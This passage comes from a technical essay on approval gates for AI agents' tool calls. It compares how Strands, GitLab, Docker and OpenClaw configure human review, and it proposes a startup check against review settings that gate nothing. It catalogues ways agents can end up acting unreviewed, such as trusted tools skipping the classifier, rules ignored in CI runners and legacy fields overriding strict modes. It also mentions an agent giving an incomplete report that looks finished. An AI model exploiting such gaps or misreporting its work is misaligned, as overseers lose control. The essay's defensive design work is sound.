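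Trust applies to a tool by name, whatever the agent does with it, so a reviewer who trusts `send_email` after seeing a note to a colleague has also approved later emails to customers. Strands has an optional classifier, a model that sends only risky calls to a person, but trusting a tool stops the classifier from checking that tool's arguments until the session ends.

GitLab's *Persistent Approvals Across Sessions* proposes keeping such decisions for longer, arguing that asking again in every session brings no security benefit when the user has already deliberately decided to trust a tool. A personal file could allow all `npm *` commands, which manage JavaScript packages, but always require approval for `npm publish *`. A call that matches no rule would still prompt the user, so exceptions could accumulate without changing the default. However, a rule as broad as `npm *` would also cover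 commands that run arbitrary scripts.

### A default policy by type of action

A product can avoid most needless prompts by shipping with a policy that distinguishes reading from writing. GitLab, which sells a platform for software development, does this for its Duo agents. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes a beta feature with these defaults:

| Type of tool | Default |
|---|---|
| Read | Always Allow |
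| Write | Always Ask |
| Delete | Always Ask |

An owner can change the mode of any tool or block it with "Always Deny". A project's rule can be stricter than its group's but not looser. For the office agent, these defaults would produce 15 prompts a day before anyone had written a rule. GitLab explains in its plan for the feature that an approved agent could previously use any of its tools, including destructive ones, and owners had no way to require approval for some of them.

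This answers the complaint about constant prompts better than holding everything does. It also covers tools added later, provided someone classifies them correctly. But a tool's type is only a rough guide to its risk. A tool that retrieves customer records counts as a read, and the financial services incident described earlier showed how much harm an unreviewed export can do. A shell tool can read, write or delete depending on the command, so a careful vendor would classify it by the worst thing it can do.

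GitLab's documentation is inconsistent about tools with no rule. It describes an order of precedence that ends with the defaults above, then says a tool with no rule at any level defaults to "Always Allow". Those defaults should cover every classified tool, so the sentence may refer only to unclassified tools. But GitLab's *Governance tool rules (Ai::ToolRule) are not applied to Duo Agent Platform*, a bug report based on the source code, finds that an unset rule falls back to asking. An administrator can set the rule explicitly to avoid relying on the default.

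The defaults also protect only where GitLab enforces them. The July 2026 version of GitLab's *Agent tool governance* warns that the rules have no effect on agents in CI/CD runners, the machines that build and test code automatically. An administrator could see "Always Ask" beside a tool that an agent in a runner uses without asking. The bug report describes a similar failure in GitLab's command-line tool and editor chat. In its example, users still received prompts for a command that an administrator had allowed, so that failure erred toward caution.

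The fix has risks of its own. In *duo_workflow_local_tool_governance*, its plan for releasing the fix gradually, GitLab warns that some users will silently stop receiving certain prompts because the software will start applying rules it had ignored. The plan also acknowledges that an error while looking up rules can make the software lose an administrator's denials, whereas GitLab's documentation says an agent receives no tools if such errors persist. The plan lists this among the problems to solve before the fix becomes generally available.

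Docker also applies a default to unlisted calls, but the user chooses it for each session. Docker's *Permissions* explains that its agent software applies "deny" rules first, then "allow" rules, and handles everything else according to the session's safety mode. The same rules can therefore produce different numbers of prompts in two sessions, and checking the rules alone would not reveal the difference.

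### One mode in place of two settings

OpenClaw has tried to remove contradictory combinations instead. Its `security` and `ask` settings have three values each, which makes nine pairs. A newer setting, `tools.exec.mode`, replaces them with a choice of five named modes. OpenClaw's *Permission modes*, in its November 2026 version, lists the pair behind each mode:

| `security` | `ask: off` | `ask: on-miss` | `ask: always` |
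|---|---|---|---|
| `deny` | Mode `deny` | No mode listed | No equivalent |
| `allowlist` | Mode `allowlist` | Mode `ask` or `auto` | No equivalent |
| `full` | Mode `full` | No equivalent | No equivalent |

The `ask` and `auto` modes share a pair but differ in who reviews an unlisted command. A person always reviews it in `ask` mode, while a model reviews eligible commands first in `auto` mode. The two remaining pairs in the `deny` row matter little because `deny` blocks every command, whatever the value of `ask`.

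The new `mode` setting avoids the uncertainty about `full` with `on-miss`, because its `ask` value always combines prompting on a miss with a list that commands can miss. But it has no option for prompting before every command, which is the strictest form of human review OpenClaw offers. An operator who wants that permanently has to keep the two older fields and leave `mode` out. OpenClaw's *Exec tool* suggests adding `/exec ask=always` to a message, but this lasts only for that message.

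OpenClaw has also become stricter about configurations that mix the old and new fields. In version 2026.6.9, the older fields overrode the new ones if someone had set them for a particular session or agent. An operator could set `mode` to `ask` for the whole system while an older entry for one agent still contained `full` and `off`, and that agent would run commands without asking. By November, OpenClaw rejected updates that mixed the two, leaving the file unchanged. The error message shows which part of the configuration is at fault and suggests a mode if an exact equivalent exists. If the older pair is incomplete, the operator has to choose the intended policy, because the software can't infer it.

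The repair command `openclaw doctor --fix` converts supported pairs in a saved configuration. It can't correct a script or template elsewhere that still sends the older fields, so automated deployments that use it will fail until someone edits it. These failures are inconvenient, but without them a deployment could appear to succeed while restoring an old policy.

One mode can also control several settings in other software. When OpenClaw runs Codex in `auto`, it typically sets Codex to `on-request`, `workspace-write` and automatic review. These override any Codex settings the operator had chosen, so an old `danger-full-access` setting can't cancel the prompts. However, `tools.exec.mode` doesn't change the separate permission setting for agents that OpenClaw runs through ACPX, its connector for other coding agents.

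A single mode doesn't gate anything by itself. OpenClaw's default on gateways and nodes is still the permissive one, now called `full`. But an operator now sees only the word `full`, where previously an `ask` value might have suggested that someone would review commands. A poorly named mode can still mislead. In Claude Code, Anthropic gives the mode that reviews every action the configuration value `default`, even though new sessions on several paid plans now start in auto mode.

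### A startup check for inert review

All three designs above allow a review setting that gates nothing. A developer can type Strands' asterisk, an administrator can set every GitLab tool to "Always Allow", and OpenClaw starts in `full`. A program could detect this by checking its effective policy before the agent starts. None of these vendors documents such a check, so the rule below is a proposal.

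Existing software does refuse to start for other configuration errors. OpenClaw won't start its gateway if the configuration contains an unknown key, a malformed type or an invalid value. Anthropic sells companies a gateway for Claude that won't start with a sign-in key that fails its requirements, such as an RSA key shorter than 2,048 bits. In both cases the program can examine the setting by itself. An inert gate is harder to detect because each setting may be valid, so the check needs more information:

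- the `review` setting, which can be `off`, `standby` or `required`
- the running agent's tools, each marked read-only or treated as consequential
- sample calls for each tool, as in a dry run
- the effective policy, including overrides and saved approvals
- who can answer a request, and what happens if nobody does
- `must_hold`, an optional list of tools that must never run without review

The value `standby` is for operators who want the approval system ready but don't yet want any action to wait for approval. Rules they write later still take effect.

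Let K again be the set of consequential sample calls. Let H contain the calls in K that can run only after a person approves them, and let R contain those that can run without a person's decision. The policy refuses the remaining calls. A call belongs in R even if the policy's answer is "ask" when a test setting approves requests automatically or an expired request counts as approved. The program refuses to start if either of these conditions holds:

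1. `review` is `required`, H is empty and R is not.
2. R contains a call to a tool on `must_hold`.

The second condition applies whatever the value of `review`. Otherwise, turning review off would make `must_hold` an inert setting too. In pseudocode:

```
if config has unknown keys, or rules name unknown tools:
    refuse("unknown names", list them)

held = []
unreviewed = []
for call in consequential_samples(running_agent.tools):
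    answer = decide(call, effective_policy)
    if answer == ASK and only_a_person_can_approve(call):
        held.append(call)
    else if answer != REFUSE:
        unreviewed.append(call)

if any call in unreviewed uses a tool in must_hold:
    refuse("protected tools would run without review", list them)

if review == "required" and held is empty and unreviewed is not empty:
    refuse("no action will wait for a person", list the tools)

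if unreviewed is not empty:
    display("these tools can run without review", list them)
```

As in the dry run, the program should also stop if a tool has no sample calls. For the office agent, K could contain the same four samples as before: emails to a colleague and a customer, and deletions of a temporary file and a signed contract.

| `review` | Policy | Calls in H | Calls in R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
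| `required` | No rules, permissive default | 0 | 4 | Refuses to start |
| `required` | Asks about all four, but a test setting approves every request | 0 | 4 | Refuses to start |
| `required` | Asks only about temporary files | 1 | 3 | Starts with a warning |
| `required` | Same, with `delete_file` on `must_hold` | 1 | 3 | Refuses to start |
| `required` | Refuses all four | 0 | 0 | Starts |
| `standby` | No rules, permissive default | 0 | 4 | Starts and shows that nothing will wait |

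A count above zero isn't enough. In the third row, a policy with one trivial rule meets this first condition, but three of the four calls still run unreviewed. Requiring a minimum coverage would only partly help, because an operator could reach 50 per cent by requiring review for colleagues' emails and temporary files while the call involving the contract still ran unreviewed. With `must_hold`, the operator instead names the actions that matter. A vendor could fill the list in advance with every tool that deletes something, much as GitLab's defaults do. An operator with a reason to allow deletions would then have to remove the tool from the list.

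An error message should let the operator correct the problem without searching the manual. OpenClaw's design for its own configuration errors, according to OpenClaw, groups the problems under one heading, gives the full path of each unknown key and names a single repair command. A message for inert review could look like this:

```
ERROR: Review is required, but no action will wait for a person.

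Cause
  review = "required"       agent.toml, line 4
  approval.ask is empty     agent.toml, line 9
  Default for other tools: allow

Tools that would run without review
  send_email, delete_file

When an agent refuses to run because its review setting gates nothing, the operator can fix the configuration in one of three ways. Setting `approval.ask = ["send_email", "delete_file"]` holds those tools for approval. Setting `review = "standby"` keeps review available but unused, and `review = "off"` turns it off.

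The agent has not started. Test a change with: agent policy check
```

Some teams have a legitimate reason to start with an empty policy, such as testing whether approval requests reach Slack before they write any rules, and `standby` lets them do so. But people may copy `standby` from one configuration to the next just to make the error go away. The error message therefore starts with the rule that would hold the tools. The settings page should also show "No action will wait for approval" for as long as that is true, so that colleagues who weren't there when someone chose `standby` can see it.

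### Strict names and repeated checks

The check depends on the program having read the whole policy. If the parser skips an unknown key, as OpenHuman's did with `always_ask`, the check may still detect that no call would wait, but it can't identify the cause. If other rules hold some calls, the operator may never learn that one rule has disappeared. The parser can solve this problem by rejecting unknown keys.

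A strict parser should also check tool names against the agent's list of tools and report any that don't exist, such as `send_emial`. If a rule names a tool from an outside server that hasn't connected yet, the program can mark the name as unresolved, check it when the server connects, and hold that server's consequential tools until then.

Strict parsing can cause problems after an update, because the new version may no longer recognise an old key. OpenClaw's *Config validation and checks* gives conflicting accounts of what happens then. It first states that startup automatically converts known old keys in simple configurations, but a few lines later it states that startup leaves old keys unchanged and refuses to run. An operator planning an unattended update needs to know which account is correct.

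The result of a startup check can also become out of date. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, complete mediation, requires a system that stores the result of an access check to update it when permissions change. An agent program should likewise repeat its startup check whenever someone adds a tool, edits a rule, saves an approval, changes the sandbox or installs a new version. GitLab's planned fix, for example, will remove some users' prompts without any change to their settings, so a check made before that update would no longer be reliable.

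If a new tool has no rule when the agent is in the middle of a task, the program can hold that tool and let the others continue. Stopping the whole agent would be excessive. OpenClaw does something similar for individual commands. It rechecks the approval policy just before a command starts, so a policy change made while the command was waiting can still block it, but the change can't stop a command that is already running.

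Repeated checks can cause trouble when an operator tightens a policy. If an edit to OpenClaw's configuration file contains a mistake, the gateway ignores the edit, keeps the previous configuration and logs the reason, which protects a working system from typing errors. But if the operator changes `full` to `ask` and misspells a different key in the same edit, the file on disk will contain `ask` while the agent continues to run every command without a prompt. OpenClaw can also refuse a change that withdraws permission while a scheduled command is starting, so the operator has to try again. Software that rejects an edit should therefore show both the error and the policy still in force.

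### Unattended jobs

Refusing to start could do damage when nobody is present. If the office agent restarts at 3 a.m. after an update and fails the check, it will do none of its work before morning, not even the 185 calls that only read or search. An operator who loses a night's work may set `review` to `off` and leave it there.

Checking earlier avoids many of these failures. OpenClaw rejects an invalid change made through its own commands before saving anything, so whoever made it sees the error immediately. A company can run the same check whenever someone edits the policy or prepares a new version for release. The startup check then has to catch only later changes, such as a change to an environment variable on the server.

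If the check fails when nobody is present, the program could also start without the consequential tools, let the agent read and search, and alert the operator. OpenClaw's ACPX settings offer a similar choice for individual prompts. When an agent needs permission and has no terminal to ask in, `fail` ends the session, while `deny` refuses the action and lets the agent continue if it can. Continuing preserves more of the work, but the agent may produce an incomplete report that looks finished, so it should state which actions it couldn't take.

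Some unattended jobs need to send an email or delete a file every night. OpenClaw's standing grants let a scheduled job on the gateway do this while other actions still need approval. A grant applies to one agent, one job and one exact command, including its working directory and environment. If any of these changes by a single byte, the next run needs approval again. The operator can also set the grant to expire after a number of days. If the job needs a new approval and no reviewer's app is connected, OpenClaw denies the request at once and returns an error with instructions for changing the policy. These narrow exceptions are safer than Permit.io's list of trusted agents, which exempts everything an agent does, but an operator with many changing jobs would have to renew the grants often.

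### When a warning is enough

A warning is enough when someone will see it before the agent can do harm, or when the gap is one the operator may have intended. It isn't enough when the only place it appears is a server log that nobody reads. The same finding can therefore justify a different response depending on whether a person is present:

| Finding | Someone is starting the agent | The agent restarts unattended |
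|---|---|---|
| No consequential call would wait, and `review` is `required` | Refuse to start and list the fixes | Withhold consequential tools and alert the operator |
| A tool on `must_hold` could run unreviewed | Refuse to start | Withhold that tool and alert the operator |
| Some other consequential calls could run unreviewed | Warn and name the tools | Start, and keep the warning on the settings page |
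| The agent has only read-only tools | Start and mention that nothing needs approval yet | Start |
| `review` is `standby` | Start and show that nothing will wait | Start, and keep the notice on the settings page |

If a vendor with many existing customers introduced the refusal immediately, it would also stop agents whose operators never relied on review. The vendor could instead issue warnings for one or two releases, count how many installations would fail, and then enforce the refusal. It could enforce the refusal on new installations from the start, since they have no working jobs to break.

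GitLab plans to show warnings about configuration problems on the settings page, though the plan doesn't specify which problems. An administrator would see such a warning at a useful moment, but only if they opened the page. Spring AI Playground's dialog, which appears when a user turns approval off for a tool, is harder to miss. But it wouldn't catch a gate that was inert from the start, because nobody would have turned anything off.

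No published study appears to compare these designs. Anthropic's experiment supports asking less often, which favours GitLab's defaults over Strands', but every tester had a working gate. The research on server software shows that programs rarely explain configuration mistakes, but it doesn't show that refusing to start leads to better settings. Refusing to start could make matters worse if most operators responded by choosing `off`.

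A researcher could test this by asking groups of operators to set up review for the same agent, with each group using a different design. The most useful measure would be the share of operators who were wrong about what their own gate did, both on the first day and after several weeks of prompts, updates and new tools.
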